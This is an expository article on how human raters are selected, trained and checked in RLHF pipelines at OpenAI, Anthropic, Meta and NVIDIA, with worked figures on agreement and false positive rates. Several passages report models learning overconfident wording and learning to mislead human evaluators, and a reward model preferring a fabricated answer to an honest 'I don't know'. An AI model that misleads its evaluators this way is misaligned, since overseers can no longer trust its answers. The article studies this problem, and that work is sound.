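# Rater guidelines, training and experience in language-model post-training

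## How ratings train a model, and what a tell is

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its outputs. It is part of post-training, the stage after a model has learned to predict text from a very large body of writing. Prediction alone does not make a useful assistant. Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF Deciphered*, call this gap an objective mismatch, because the first stage of training fits the model to the statistics of language, while a user wants an answer to a question or a funny joke. Nobody can write down a formula for what makes a joke funny, but people can recognise a funny joke when they read one, and RLHF turns their judgments into training data.

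Companies pay raters, also called labelers, annotators or crowdworkers in papers, to judge model outputs. Raters work from guidelines, which are written instructions on what to reward and how to trade one quality against another. Both what raters notice and what they overlook affect the model trained on their ratings.

### The rating loop

The standard recipe is close to the one OpenAI used for InstructGPT, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). Raters first write some sample answers, and the language model learns to imitate them. Next, raters see several outputs for the same prompt and mark which they prefer. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict those choices. It takes in a prompt and an output and returns a single number. Finally, the language model writes answers to new prompts, the reward model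 scores each one, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

In that last step, the reward model scores the outputs instead of the raters. For InstructGPT, raters ranked outputs for about 33,000 prompts, and the last step then ran on 31,000 prompts with no human labels. The reward model's scores can be wrong for outputs unlike any the raters judged.

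The cycle can then repeat with the improved model. Raters compare its outputs, and a new reward model learns from those comparisons. The online textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (the RLHF Book) lists cost and the need for ratings of the very model being trained as the two main difficulties with preference data today. The model that raters judge therefore keeps changing, partly in response to their own earlier choices.

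Turning choices into scores takes a little mathematics. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* gives the usual formula, the Bradley–Terry model of 1952. If the reward model gives outputs A and B the scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the predicted chance that a rater prefers A is

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

The predicted chance that a rater prefers one response to another depends only on the difference between their scores. Equal scores mean a 50% chance, a lead of one point means about 73%, and a lead of three points means about 95%. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' actual choices as likely as possible.

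The reward model's single score combines everything a rater cared about in an answer, from its truth to its tone. The model has no separate access to the facts. If raters pick true answers because they checked them, the score will tend to track truth. But if they pick answers for a quality that often accompanies truth, the score will track that quality, even when an answer has one without the other. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) names length and agreement with the user's beliefs as such qualities.

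### Confidence without accuracy

Confident wording is one example. Suppose a model answers 100 factual questions and gets 60 right. It hedges 40 of its answers with "I think" or "I'm not certain", and 30 of those are wrong. When raters compare a hedged and a plain version of the same answer, they tend to pick the plain one, because it reads better and they have no time to look the fact up. The reward model learns to score hedged answers lower. The language model trains on those scores and stops hedging, but it still gets 60 of the same 100 questions right.

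The numbers are invented, but researchers have observed the main steps in real systems. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou and colleagues (2024) gave an open reward model questions with only the opening words of a response, so that the scores reflected wording alone. Plain openings averaged 4.03, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. In the GPT-3 and LLaMA-2 model families, base models hedged more often than they used emphatic wording, and the versions with RLHF did the opposite. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) reports a similar shift in the scores models gave when asked how confident they were. After RLHF, the scores clustered near the top of the scale, whereas before it they were more spread out.

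Raters showed only a slight bias against hedging, although the reward model penalized it heavily. In the datasets used to train the reward model, Zhou and colleagues found hedges in 5.02% of the texts that people rejected and 4.47% of the texts they chose. Emphatic wording was also slightly more common in the rejected texts, so raters were marking down expressions of doubt more than they were rewarding emphasis.

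### Agreement rate and false positive rate

A company can check its raters' judgments with two measures, which can move independently. The agreement rate is the share of items on which two people, or a rater and a researcher, give the same judgment. The false positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that raters accept as correct. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) uses it to test whether RLHF makes a model's mistakes harder to catch. The false positive rate is often harder to measure because someone has to know which outputs are wrong, whereas the agreement rate requires only two sets of judgments.

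Suppose two raters judge each of the earlier 100 answers as acceptable or not. Both use the same rule of thumb, accepting plain answers and rejecting hedged ones.

| | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that are right | 60 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| Answers the raters accept | 60 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
| Wrong answers the raters accept (false positive rate) | 10 of 40 (25%) | 40 of 40 (100%) |
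| Agreement between the raters | 100% | 100% |

Before RLHF, 60 of the 100 answers are right and the raters accept 60, but they accept ten wrong answers and reject ten right ones. After RLHF, they accept all 100. Approval has risen by 40 points with no gain in accuracy. The two raters agree on every answer both before and after, because they apply the same bad rule.

Real raters are less uniform than this, but Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, found a milder version of the same problem. They asked crowdworkers to mark errors in model outputs and measured agreement with a statistic that corrects for chance and has a maximum of 1. Agreement was good by the researchers' standards, ranging from 0.64 for factual errors to 0.94 for refusals to answer. In another experiment, they used hidden instructions to make models answer either authoritatively or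 cautiously, then checked 300 of the outputs themselves. The crowdworkers had undercounted factual errors, especially in assertive answers. The researchers concede that their own checks were not strictly unbiased. Even so, the crowdworkers agreed fairly well with each other and still missed the same kind of error.

### Two kinds of tell

A tell is a recurring feature of a model's outputs that a person can learn to recognise. An error tell is one that signals that an answer is more likely to be wrong or misleading. The hedge in the invented example was an error tell, since three quarters of the hedged answers were wrong, against one in six of the plain ones. Wen and colleagues describe a more natural case, in which a model arguing for a wrong answer would start out defending one option and end up defending the other. After RLHF, its arguments became more consistent but hardly more correct,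 so an error tell can disappear while the errors remain.

An origin tell shows only that a model wrote the text. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, collected many such tells from people who were good at spotting machine-written articles. These include frequent use of the words "testament" and "crucial", formulaic sentence and document structures, and vague, optimistic conclusions. All of them can appear in a true article as easily as in a false one.

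The rating loop may produce some origin tells. Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, had two versions of Meta's Llama 3.2, one from before training on human preferences and one from after, continue scientific abstracts. The later version used "nuanced" more than 80 times as often. They then showed people pairs of abstracts of matched length, one containing more words of this kind, and across 4,039 ratings people chose that one 52.4% of the time. A reward model can pick up even this slight preference, and training can amplify it. The two versions of Llama also differ in other parts of their training, so the loop is a likely source of these words but may not be the only one.

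The distinction matters because a person can be good with one kind of tell and poor with the other. In *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, Kabir and colleagues (2023) gave 12 programmers pairs of answers to coding questions, one from ChatGPT and one from a human on the forum Stack Overflow. The participants could search the web and run the code. They identified ChatGPT's answer 80.75% of the time but failed to spot incorrect answers 39.34% of the time. Six of them had used writing style to identify ChatGPT, but when asked afterwards what had misled them, seven of the 12 mentioned logical, comprehensive and readable explanations.

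This study was small, with 56 rated pairs, and its participants did not entirely separate the two kinds of tell. Five said that strange or impossible errors had helped them identify the machine, and an error that no human would make is a tell of both kinds. But larger studies also suggest that knowing the author does little to change a reader's judgment of the content. Rządeczka, Wodziński and colleagues (2026), in *Intellectual Humility as a Cognitive Filter for AI-Generated Health Misinformation*, had 99 students each read one of three AI-written dialogues about exercise and mental health, two of them pseudoscientific. Students who recognised that an AI was involved rated credibility at 4.11 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.18 for students who thought both speakers were human. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive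 Effects*, told some of their 1,601 American participants that an AI had written a policy message, and found no significant change in how accurate people judged it to be. They had corrected the factual errors in the messages beforehand, so their result is about trust in machine prose generally and cannot show that people believe its false claims.

Raters have little need for tells that a model wrote a text, because their job is to judge model outputs and they usually know the source. A rater who has learned to object to the word "testament" may judge style better but be no better at catching an invented statistic.

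### Does experience make raters harder to fool?

The question is whether training and long tenure make raters harder or easier to fool than newcomers. Tenure is how long, or over how many items, one person has rated for the same project. Raters are harder to fool if they have a lower false positive rate on comparable outputs. A higher agreement rate or greater skill at recognizing machine-written prose would not settle the question.

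Some evidence suggests that people's judgment changes within one sitting, and that judgments of origin and truth can change differently. In *Can Humans Tell?*, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) asked people to rate news fragments on separate scales for who wrote them and whether they were real. Accuracy improved over the first 15 to 20 items and declined after about 30. In a second analysis from the same platform, *Interrupting the Chain* (2026), Loth and colleagues report that accuracy at spotting fake news fell from 71.2% over the first ten items to 60.9% over items 21 to 30, while accuracy on origin stayed at about 56%.

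These curves are rough. The median participant in the first analysis judged only 12 items, so those who reached the thirtieth were an unusual minority, and the decline in the second is reported as exploratory. The two analyses also differ on prior experience. Self-reported familiarity with fake news was correlated with better judgments of origin in one (a correlation of .35) but had almost no relation to accuracy in the other. Fatigue within a session also differs from the effect of working on one project for a long time, though working conditions may matter there too. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) proposes, as a plausible and testable hypothesis, that these conditions can shift what raters notice, tolerate or reward.

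The question has three possible answers, and more than one could be true, since the same rater might respond differently to different tells. The first is that raters learn to recognise a model's error tells after seeing enough of its outputs, and so accept fewer wrong answers. The second is that raters habituate, so that a feature which once made them stop and check has less effect the more they see it, and long-serving raters accept errors a newcomer would question. The third is that training teaches raters the guideline, so they agree more and more with the researchers who wrote it, but their false positive rate stays the same.

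## OpenAI's instructions and training for summarization and InstructGPT raters

The two fullest public accounts of rater training come from OpenAI. In 2020 the company had raters compare short summaries of Reddit posts. In 2022 it described InstructGPT, whose raters judged answers to requests of almost every kind. Several researchers worked on both projects and brought their methods for working with raters from the first to the second. They wrote a good deal about what they taught raters and how they checked their work, but very little about how long raters stayed.

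### Training raters to agree with researchers

The summarization project grew out of problems with an earlier OpenAI project, in which raters liked summaries that copied sentences from the source text and often disagreed with the researchers about quality. The raters gave high marks to summaries that the researchers thought average. According to *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, OpenAI's web article on the 2020 work, this made the trained models worse.

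OpenAI hired contractors it could train. It found about 80 through the freelancing site Upwork and two labeling companies, Scale and Lionbridge, and paid them by the hour rather than per summary. Of the 21 who answered a voluntary survey, 45% were American and 30% Filipino, and most had a university degree.

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, defined the task as producing summaries that were as good as possible by the researchers' own judgment. They hired raters because they had no time to make all the comparisons themselves. Under that definition, a rater who disagrees with the researchers is mistaken. They accept that this would be a poor standard for more contested tasks, where they think people affected by the technology should help define good behavior. They thought it was good enough for summaries of Reddit posts, and trained their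 raters to apply it.

### What a summarization rater did

The researchers first compared many summaries themselves. They then hired a few raters to do the same, and discussed the disagreements before drafting instructions for the other raters.

Before their work counted, new raters completed a paid onboarding session in which they all judged the same set of summaries. On some items, the rater chose a summary and immediately learned which one the researchers had preferred and why. OpenAI kept the raters who were fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough. Stiennon and colleagues do not report either threshold or how many people failed.

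The written instructions included a table translating Reddit slang, a worked example of a comparison, and a list of six qualities of a good summary. In rough order of weight, a summary should capture the essence of the post and be clear, accurate, true to the post's purpose, concise and similar in style. OpenAI gave no formula for trading these qualities against each other and told raters they would learn this "through practice and feedback on our website". The written instructions therefore leave out a good part of what the raters learned.

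For each comparison, the rater first read the two summaries without the post and wrote down what each one seemed to mean. Stiennon and colleagues call these notes "naive interpretations". They brought out ambiguities in the summaries, because a reader who already knows the story can fill a gap without noticing it. The rater then used a nine-point scale to mark which summary was better and how confident they were.

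OpenAI's *Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback* (2020), the public release of the project's code and data, includes a rater's comparison of two summaries of a Reddit post. The post's author had been in a collision that pushed their car two or three meters along the road, and wanted someone to investigate the other driver's speed. A model's summary turned the distance into "2-3m damage to my car" and left it unclear who had been speeding. The rater wrote, "Was the accident caused by driving fast." The user's own summary initially did no better, and the rater wrote, "Unclear what happened." The rater ultimately chose the user's summary, marking 8 on the nine-point scale.

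The confusion about speed is visible from the model's summary alone, but a reader has to compare the summary with the post to see that "2-3m damage" is false. Raters in this project always had the post, so checking took little effort. Stiennon and colleagues remark that an inaccurate summary is easy to notice, since one only has to read the original.

Raters also scored some summaries from 1 to 7 for coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality. A summary containing any statement not in the source, however small, could score at most 5 for accuracy. In one released rating, a human-written summary of a football report put Newcastle United 13th in the league, a position the article never mentions. The rater queried this in the notes ("13th??"), objected to another sentence as misleading, and gave the summary a 5 for accuracy.

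Most comparisons went to a single rater, but 10% to 20% of each rater's items came from a shared pool. Several raters judged these shared items, which served as a running calibration round in which OpenAI could compare and correct their judgments and show them the cases on which they had disagreed. The researchers occasionally did the task too, and calculated how confident each rater had to be for their choices to match the researchers' 80% of the time. They used those thresholds to pick the more reliable judgments for testing reward models.

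Raters had a shared chat room where they could ask questions and debate hard cases with each other. They could also come to office hours, and researchers occasionally went through disagreements with individual raters by video call. In most batches, the researchers repeated one type of comparison to detect labeler drift, a gradual change in the standards raters apply.

OpenAI kept good raters for the life of the project and dismissed the weakest, so the raters who stayed longest were a selected group. If they judged differently from newcomers, the reason may have been this selection rather than their experience.

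### How often people agreed

A rater who chose at random between two summaries would agree with a researcher half the time. Stiennon and colleagues published these figures, leaving out comparisons on which someone had no preference:

| Who agreed with whom | Agreement rate |
|---|---|
| Raters with researchers, on summaries by one small model | 77% ± 2 |
| Researchers with each other, on the same kind of summaries | 73% ± 4 |
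| Raters with researchers, estimate for all the training data | 73% ± 3 |
| Raters with each other, on the training data | 72% |
| Majority choice of three raters with researchers | 77% |
| Researchers with each other, after discussing the items | about 95% |

The figures suggest that raters ended up agreeing with the researchers about as often as the researchers agreed with one another. The 77% that OpenAI put forward for agreement between raters and researchers is four points higher than the figure for agreement among researchers, but the margins are one standard error, so a gap of that size is well within chance.

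The 77% also covers only the kind of comparison that the researchers had judged most often themselves. Agreement ranged from about 65% for the least proficient raters on the hardest pairs to about 85% for the most proficient raters on the easiest. The hardest pairs were two summaries by the same model after reinforcement learning. The data for the project's first reward model had no such pairs, while the data for its last had more than 8,000. A rater's agreement rate could therefore have fallen over those months even as they became more skilled.

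Discussion raised the researchers' agreement to about 95%. Some of their disagreements must have been oversights that a colleague could point out. But people also persuade each other to change answers that weren't oversights, and an agreement rate doesn't show which happened.

The gain from polling three raters can be checked with a little arithmetic. Suppose every pair has one better summary, and each person independently picks it with probability $p$. Two people then agree with probability

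$$p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

An agreement rate of 72% corresponds to a $p$ of about 0.83. A majority of three raters would then pick the better summary about 92% of the time and match a single researcher about 78% of the time, close to the observed 77%. This is only a rough model because real pairs differ in difficulty, but it is consistent with the idea that much of the disagreement came from independent mistakes, which extra votes cancel out, although they can't correct mistakes that all the raters share.

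OpenAI also tried throwing out its less reliable data, which generally made the reward model less accurate. Leaving out raters with poor agreement rates did not help. Choices that raters had made with low confidence were less useful than confident ones but still better to keep. Accuracy here means how well the reward model predicts raters' choices, including their mistaken ones, so these results do not show that the weaker raters were nearly as good as the rest.

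An experiment with edited summaries was the project's closest test of whether raters noticed small faults. Some raters improved summaries with the smallest changes they could, and others then chose between the original and edited versions. The second group preferred the edited version 84.1% of the time, so in roughly one case in six a rater missed or rejected an improvement that another rater had thought worth making. Not every edit corrected a false statement, and comparing two versions is easier than finding the fault in a single answer.

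When the edit made a summary shorter, raters preferred the edited version less often, 76.4% of the time, and the larger reward model preferred it only 62.6% of the time. OpenAI found that its raters generally tended to prefer longer summaries, even though conciseness was one of the six qualities in the instructions, and its models came to write summaries of the maximum permitted length. After correcting for length, raters' preference for the larger model's summaries over human-written ones fell from 70% to 65%. The training may have done little to change this preference for longer summaries, or raters may have been following the instructions, which listed essence first, since a longer summary can capture more of the essence of a post.

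### The InstructGPT entry test

The InstructGPT raters had a far wider job. They judged stories, factual answers, rewritten text and chat, and some of the requests were on sensitive subjects. Ouyang and colleagues chose about 40 contractors from a larger pool of candidates, again through Upwork and Scale, with a screening process in four parts:

1. Candidates flagged sensitive text, meaning anything that could provoke strong negative feelings, and the researchers compared the flags with their own.
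2. Candidates ranked several model outputs for the same prompt, and the researchers compared these rankings with their own too.
3. Candidates wrote answers to a few sensitive prompts that called for nuance, and the researchers scored each answer from 1 to 7.
4. Candidates named the topics or cultural groups for which they felt able to identify sensitive speech.

OpenAI used the self-assessment because it wanted a team that could recognize offensive material about many different groups, but it could not legally hire people by demographic category. For the other parts, it had soft cutoffs of 75% agreement on flags and on rankings, and an average of 6 out of 7 for the written answers. The researchers made the final choice subjectively from anonymized results.

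Three of the four parts dealt with sensitive content, which was OpenAI's concern in this project. No part specifically tested whether candidates could find a false statement. Candidates would have needed to notice some errors to match the researchers' rankings, but someone with good taste who was poor at spotting factual errors could plausibly have passed.

Raters who passed the screening went through onboarding, received detailed instructions for each task, and could ask questions in a shared chat room. Ouyang and colleagues say they worked closely with raters, as in the summarization project, but do not describe the practice items or how long the training took.

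In the rating interface, a rater gave each output an overall score from 1 to 7 and answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether it gave harmful advice. The rater then ranked between four and nine outputs for the same prompt. A ranking of nine outputs yields 36 pairs for the reward model, so a single lapse of attention could affect several comparisons. OpenAI also asked at one stage whether each output was potentially harmful, but dropped the question because raters had to guess too much about how someone would use the text.

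The InstructGPT raters agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, nearly the same rate as in the summarization project. Held-out raters, who had not been screened and had produced no training data, agreed with each other slightly more often.

### The InstructGPT guideline

The InstructGPT paper includes a long excerpt from the rater guidelines, which instruct raters to look for outputs that are helpful, truthful and harmless. A helpful output follows the user's intention, uses clear language, answers the question the user meant to ask and does not ramble. A truthful output is accurate and does not mislead, so a summary should contain no invented details. A harmless output causes no physical, psychological or social harm to people and no damage to property, the environment or important institutions.

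In one example under truthfulness, a user asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail. The output should reject the false premise, and answering "It's not totally clear" counts as misleading. Raters can therefore have a good reason to mark down an expression of doubt, even if they have no preference for confident prose.

The excerpt defines truth but gives no method for checking it. This hardly matters for a summary, because the source is on the screen. An answer from general knowledge is harder to check, since the rater must already know the fact or look it up. Lambert (2023), a machine-learning researcher, borrowed from this guideline in *Comparison Labeling Instructions* and asked raters to do some light research on unfamiliar topics or skip the item. These instructions dropped most of the rest of the guideline, including the separate definitions of truth and harm. Raters moved a slider from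 1 to 8 to show which of two responses was more helpful, meaning the one they personally found more useful.

In the excerpt from OpenAI's instructions, truthfulness and harmlessness usually outweigh helpfulness when the three conflict. Raters should still prefer an output that is much more helpful and only slightly less truthful or harmless, unless the subject is a high-stakes one such as medicine, law or loan applications.

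A user might ask for a day's walking route through a city and get two outputs, one a full route that gives a museum's closing time wrong by half an hour, the other correct but only two sentences long. Under the exception, a rater should prefer the full route. If the request were about the dose of a medicine, the rater should prefer the correct output, even if the error in the other were just as small. A rater can therefore apply the guideline correctly and still prefer an answer with a false detail. To count the errors these raters missed, a researcher would first have to separate the errors they overlooked from those they had considered and accepted.

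If two outputs were about equally helpful but flawed in different ways, OpenAI told raters to rank the one more likely to harm the user lower, or to mark a tie if the task left this unclear. For borderline cases in general, raters were to ask themselves which output they would rather receive from a customer assistant.

OpenAI published in full a separate set of instructions for judging toxic text. Raters scored how toxic an output was, how toxic it was compared with the prompt, and how plausible it was as a continuation, and then ranked the outputs. The plausibility scale runs from 1 to 7, but a later passage gives 2 as the score of a plausible output. Ouyang and colleagues say they kept revising their instructions during the project, partly to fix confusing or inconsistent passages. Raters who stayed through those revisions will have learned more than one version of the rules.

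### Opposite priorities in training and evaluation

The printed excerpt comes from the instructions for the final evaluations, which took place after training. While raters were producing the training data, OpenAI told them to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. It reversed this order for the final evaluations because, as Ouyang and colleagues put it, truthfulness and harmlessness were what they really cared about.

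The researchers had a practical reason for the difference. A model that puts harmlessness first must sometimes refuse a request, and they left decisions about when it should to later work. Different uses carry different risks, and a model trained to refuse might also turn down innocent requests.

The same team of contractors produced the training data and did the final evaluations, so they had to switch from one order of priorities to the other. Suppose a user asks how to treat a minor burn, and one output is thorough and clear but includes a wrong step, while the other is correct but vague. In the final evaluations, raters should prefer the vague answer because medical advice is high-stakes. When producing training data, a rater could have chosen the thorough answer and still followed the instructions, and the reward model would then have learned to give similar answers higher scores.

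If InstructGPT gave a confident wrong answer, its raters may have missed errors of that kind, or they may have seen them and ranked helpfulness higher, as OpenAI had asked. The published record doesn't show which happened. OpenAI's *InstructGPT* (2022), the project's public code page, links to the instructions for the final evaluations and for toxic text, but not to those for the training data. OpenAI has published little about the training rules beyond their order of priority.

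Putting helpfulness first did not make the model less truthful overall. On tasks where outputs should use only information from the prompt, such as summarizing a text, raters found made-up information in 21% of InstructGPT's outputs and 41% of GPT-3's. This improvement came where errors were easiest to catch, because raters could check the outputs against the prompt, as in the summarization project. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions whose right answers are not in the prompt, human judges found a smaller but significant improvement.

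### How much one person rated

Neither project's researchers published how long their raters had worked for them. A rough estimate is possible for the summarization project because OpenAI released 64,832 comparisons with an anonymous code for each rater. *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (2024) used the five raters who had made the most comparisons in the training data, and the fifth had made 5,373.

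Stiennon and colleagues say the training set took thousands of hours of work. If its roughly 65,000 comparisons took between 2,000 and 10,000 hours, and these five people worked at an average pace, their 5,373 comparisons took between 165 and 830 hours, or about one to five months of full-time work. They may have spread it over a much longer period. The released example has a batch label, which gives a rough order of work, but no date.

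The work was also very unevenly spread. *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback* (2024) used part of the same data, in which the top 40 raters had made 38,065 training comparisons. The top ten made 23,299 of them, or 61%. A good share of the reward model's training data therefore came from raters with a lot of experience, which may have improved or worsened their judgment.

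Even this estimate can't be made for InstructGPT, because OpenAI's code page has samples of the model's writing but no ratings. The closest thing to evidence on long service is a satisfaction survey with 19 replies, in which some raters called the work repetitive.

OpenAI kept much of this system for *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022). Contractors again worked for an hourly wage, received instructions and feedback over Slack, and generally shared 5% of their tasks in groups of ten so that the researchers could measure agreement. OpenAI also gave them a new kind of task, which was to write misleading answers with serious but hard-to-spot flaws and then write critiques pointing the flaws out. A company could use such answers to measure its raters' false positive rate. For the summarization and InstructGPT raters, OpenAI published agreement rates but no false positive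 rate.

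## Raters in Anthropic's, Meta's and later pipelines

OpenAI chose raters who agreed with its researchers, and in the summarization project it kept correcting them as they worked. Other companies did less of this, or have published less about it. In 2022 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, mostly let its raters decide for themselves what made a response good. In 2023 Meta gave candidates four entry tests, but it has not published the instructions its raters followed when comparing responses. In 2025 the chipmaker NVIDIA divided the rating among thousands of people, and the company Skywork AI let its raters consult other language models.

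### How Anthropic chose its raters

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), raters held open-ended conversations with a model. At each turn the model offered two responses, and the rater chose one and continued from there. In some conversations the rater asked for help and picked the more helpful and honest response. In others the rater tried to provoke bad behavior, a practice called red-teaming, and picked the more harmful one.

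Anthropic's researchers largely let raters decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. They hoped that varied data and the wisdom of the crowd would be as valuable as a smaller dataset with stricter checks. Anthropic's raters had no reference answers to match, unlike those in OpenAI's summarization project, where the researchers' own judgments were the standard.

Anthropic began with American workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a marketplace for small online tasks, who held the site's "Masters" qualification. The researchers then read conversations by the most prolific workers, roughly 20 people who had produced about 80% of the data, and judged the conversations mainly on sophistication and variety. They used these assessments to choose "select" workers, whom they kept for the rest of the project, and added others from Upwork after a similarly light check.

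Raters could get on the list without showing that they were good at judging between two responses. Bai and colleagues conjectured that people who wrote well and held interesting conversations would also be better judges. They also had raters review each other's conversations, and a rater's performance as a reviewer poorly matched the researchers' spot-checks of that rater's own conversations. This is only weak evidence against the conjecture, because the review scores were noisy.

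Many projects check raters against golden labels, which are answers that researchers have carefully worked out for a small set of items. Anthropic found this hard to adapt to free conversation. Raters who often brought up difficult topics tended to get lower agreement scores because the two responses were harder to tell apart, and the models changed so often that the comparisons kept changing too. The researchers later measured their agreement with raters at only about 63%.

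Anthropic regularly gave high-priority tasks to about 30 select workers, around half from MTurk and half from Upwork. The MTurk workers made 80% to 85% of this group's comparisons in a typical week. They took on more work, and because Anthropic paid them by the task, they had a reason to keep conversations quick.

The project's helpfulness data contains about 118,000 comparisons. If about 15 MTurk workers made 80% of them, each made roughly 6,300 on average, a number in the same range as for OpenAI's busiest summarization raters. The true average may be lower, because a wider pool of workers supplied some of the early data and the group's membership changed. But Anthropic discarded comparisons in which the rater expressed only the weakest preference, so the workers judged more pairs than the dataset contains.

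### Anthropic's warnings about invented facts

Anthropic left the meaning of "helpful" open but gave raters some specific warnings. When raters opened the interface, they saw short instructions with a link to a longer page for conversations that asked for help. On that page, Anthropic described made-up facts, websites and statistics as the most common bad behaviors, and asked raters to fact-check specific claims and be very careful not to reward false ones.

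In one of its examples, a user with a cat has just got a dog and wants the two to get along. One response links to a website with "great advice", and the page warns that the model has no internet access and very often makes up sites. Another invents a statistic, that 70% of pet owners have this problem, and wrongly recommends always feeding the animals right next to each other. In a third, the model claims to have asked its son Cody, who is good with animals. The best response suggests introducing the pets slowly, giving each its own space, and seeing a professional if there are serious problems.

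A second example concerns the price of a flight from Dallas to Atlanta. The page calls an exact price of $317 a terrible response, because the model could not know it. The better response in the example admits this and guesses a few hundred dollars. Raters who followed the page would therefore have rewarded some expressions of doubt.

These warnings list signs of likely error. An unexplained link, a suspiciously exact number or a claim to have looked something up should have put a rater on guard before they checked anything. A new rater who had read the page would have known these signs from the first day. If long-serving raters on this project caught errors better than new ones, they must have learned something beyond the list or learned to apply it more reliably.

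Raters did not always act on the warning signs they knew. Bai and colleagues say they did not expect raters to do much fact-checking, and that raters often preferred responses with dead links. The reward model trained on these ratings had a related weakness. In a separate test, it strongly preferred a misleading response about American presidential elections to an honest "I don't know". The misleading response claimed to come from a Google search and gave the wrong number of electors. Anthropic's researchers had written it, so it may have been unlike anything the reward model had seen in training. But in all three test items on which the reward model was both confident and wrong, it preferred a thorough, misleading answer to an admission of ignorance.

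Anthropic gave more advice as the project went on. It was in touch with the select workers daily over Slack, where it discussed hard cases with them, and partway through the project it sent them a list of more advanced things to try. It suggested asking nonsense questions, such as why it is important to include machine screws when cooking pasta. Raters can catch a false answer to such a question without doing any research. Anthropic also suggested in the list that workers could count factual mistakes about important matters as harmful when red-teaming.

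### Meta's four tests

Meta's raters also wrote their own prompts. Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) report in *LLAMA 2* that a rater saw two responses from different versions of the model, chose one, and marked it as significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better. Helpfulness and safety were separate tasks with separate guidelines. For safety, the rater also recorded whether each response was safe.

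Meta collected 1,418,091 of these comparisons in weekly batches. It gathered new ones for each improved version of the model, so a rater who stayed for several months would have judged several versions, and the telltale signs they learned from an early one might have been out of date by the end.

Candidates for Meta's annotation work took four tests:

| Test | What candidates did | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
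| 1 | Grammar, reading comprehension and writing style, in 50 minutes | 90% on the first part, then an average of 4 on the other two |
| 2 | 42 questions on sensitive topics and ranking answers, including two written answers | Agreement with Meta on 80%, and 4 out of 5 for the written answers |
| 3 | 31 questions on grading and ranking answers | Agreement with Meta's team on more than 26 |
| 4 | Written responses to at least 6 of 18 prompts | An average above 4 |

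The third test looks strict. A candidate had to match Meta's team on at least 27 of the 31 questions, or 87%, while OpenAI's summarization raters matched their researchers on about 73% to 77% of comparisons. If Meta's questions had been as hard as those comparisons, a candidate with a true agreement rate of 75% would have had about a one in twelve chance of passing. Either Meta chose clearer cases, or it hired people whose judgments were unusually close to its own team's. Meta gathered answers from several team members before setting the test but does not say how it handled questions on which they disagreed.

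As with InstructGPT's screening, a high score shows that a candidate shared the company's standards. Some questions may have required candidates to spot factual errors, but Meta doesn't report how many false answers its successful candidates accepted. Touvron and colleagues say candidates who averaged above 4 on the last test had "passed the training", but they describe no lessons, practice items or feedback.

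### Whether the tests covered preference raters

Meta used people to write example answers and to compare responses. In *Decoding Alignment*, Chalkidis (2025) surveyed what the developers of six model families had disclosed about such work. He interprets all four of Meta's tests as applying to the people who wrote examples, and says it is unknown whether they also applied to those who compared responses.

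The most natural reading of Meta's wording is that one selection process supplied both the people who wrote and the people who ranked answers. The appendix containing the tests mentions both kinds of work before turning to the details of the annotation process, and it describes the tests as a way of selecting people for "our different data collection tasks". Two of the four tests include ranking answers, which would be an odd thing to test so thoroughly in people who would only write. However, Meta does not say that everyone had to pass every test, so it may have used different parts for different jobs.

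Chalkidis's account of the rest of the appendix is better supported. The appendix describes a team of content managers who reviewed annotations, corrected small faults, and rejected those that needed major changes, with written feedback. They checked that each answer fit the conversation, followed the instructions, had no language errors and avoided harmful content. These criteria make sense for a written answer but hardly for a choice between two responses. They also leave out factual accuracy, although Meta had asked its writers to be truthful.

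The published instructions are for writers too. They call for answers that are informative, truthful, relevant, clear and harmless, and give harmlessness priority when a prompt could lead to a problematic response. Meta says its raters applied specified guidelines when comparing responses, but it doesn't reproduce any of them in full.

Meta also doesn't say how many raters it had. If each comparison took five minutes, 1.4 million would take about 118,000 hours, or nearly 60 years of full-time work for one person. Meta developed the model over several months, so it must have used many more people than the 30 or 40 in Anthropic's and OpenAI's core teams. Researchers can't have known all of them individually, and the kind of close contact OpenAI describes would have been difficult.

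Meta kept a similar process for Llama 3 and ran it for six rounds. Raters could now also improve the response they had chosen, by editing it or telling the model what to fix (*The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, 2024). An edit is more informative than a choice because it shows what the rater thought was wrong. Meta checked the quality of the data and gave raters "systematic, actionable feedback", but published no examples of the feedback or measure of whether it helped.

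### Thousands of specialists

For the NVIDIA dataset described in *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), more than 6,400 people in 77 countries and regions judged responses to general, scientific, programming and multilingual prompts. Raters needed a relevant degree for scientific prompts, experience as software engineers for programming prompts, and fluency in the language for multilingual prompts. Two outside companies, Scale AI and Translated, recruited and managed the raters.

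Three to five people independently judged each item, and the final dataset has 40,476 items. That is an average of about 19 to 32 judgments per person, not counting items that NVIDIA discarded. Some people will have done far more than others. The raters may also have had years of experience on other projects for the same companies, but NVIDIA does not report this. On this project alone, the typical rater had far less exposure than Anthropic's select workers.

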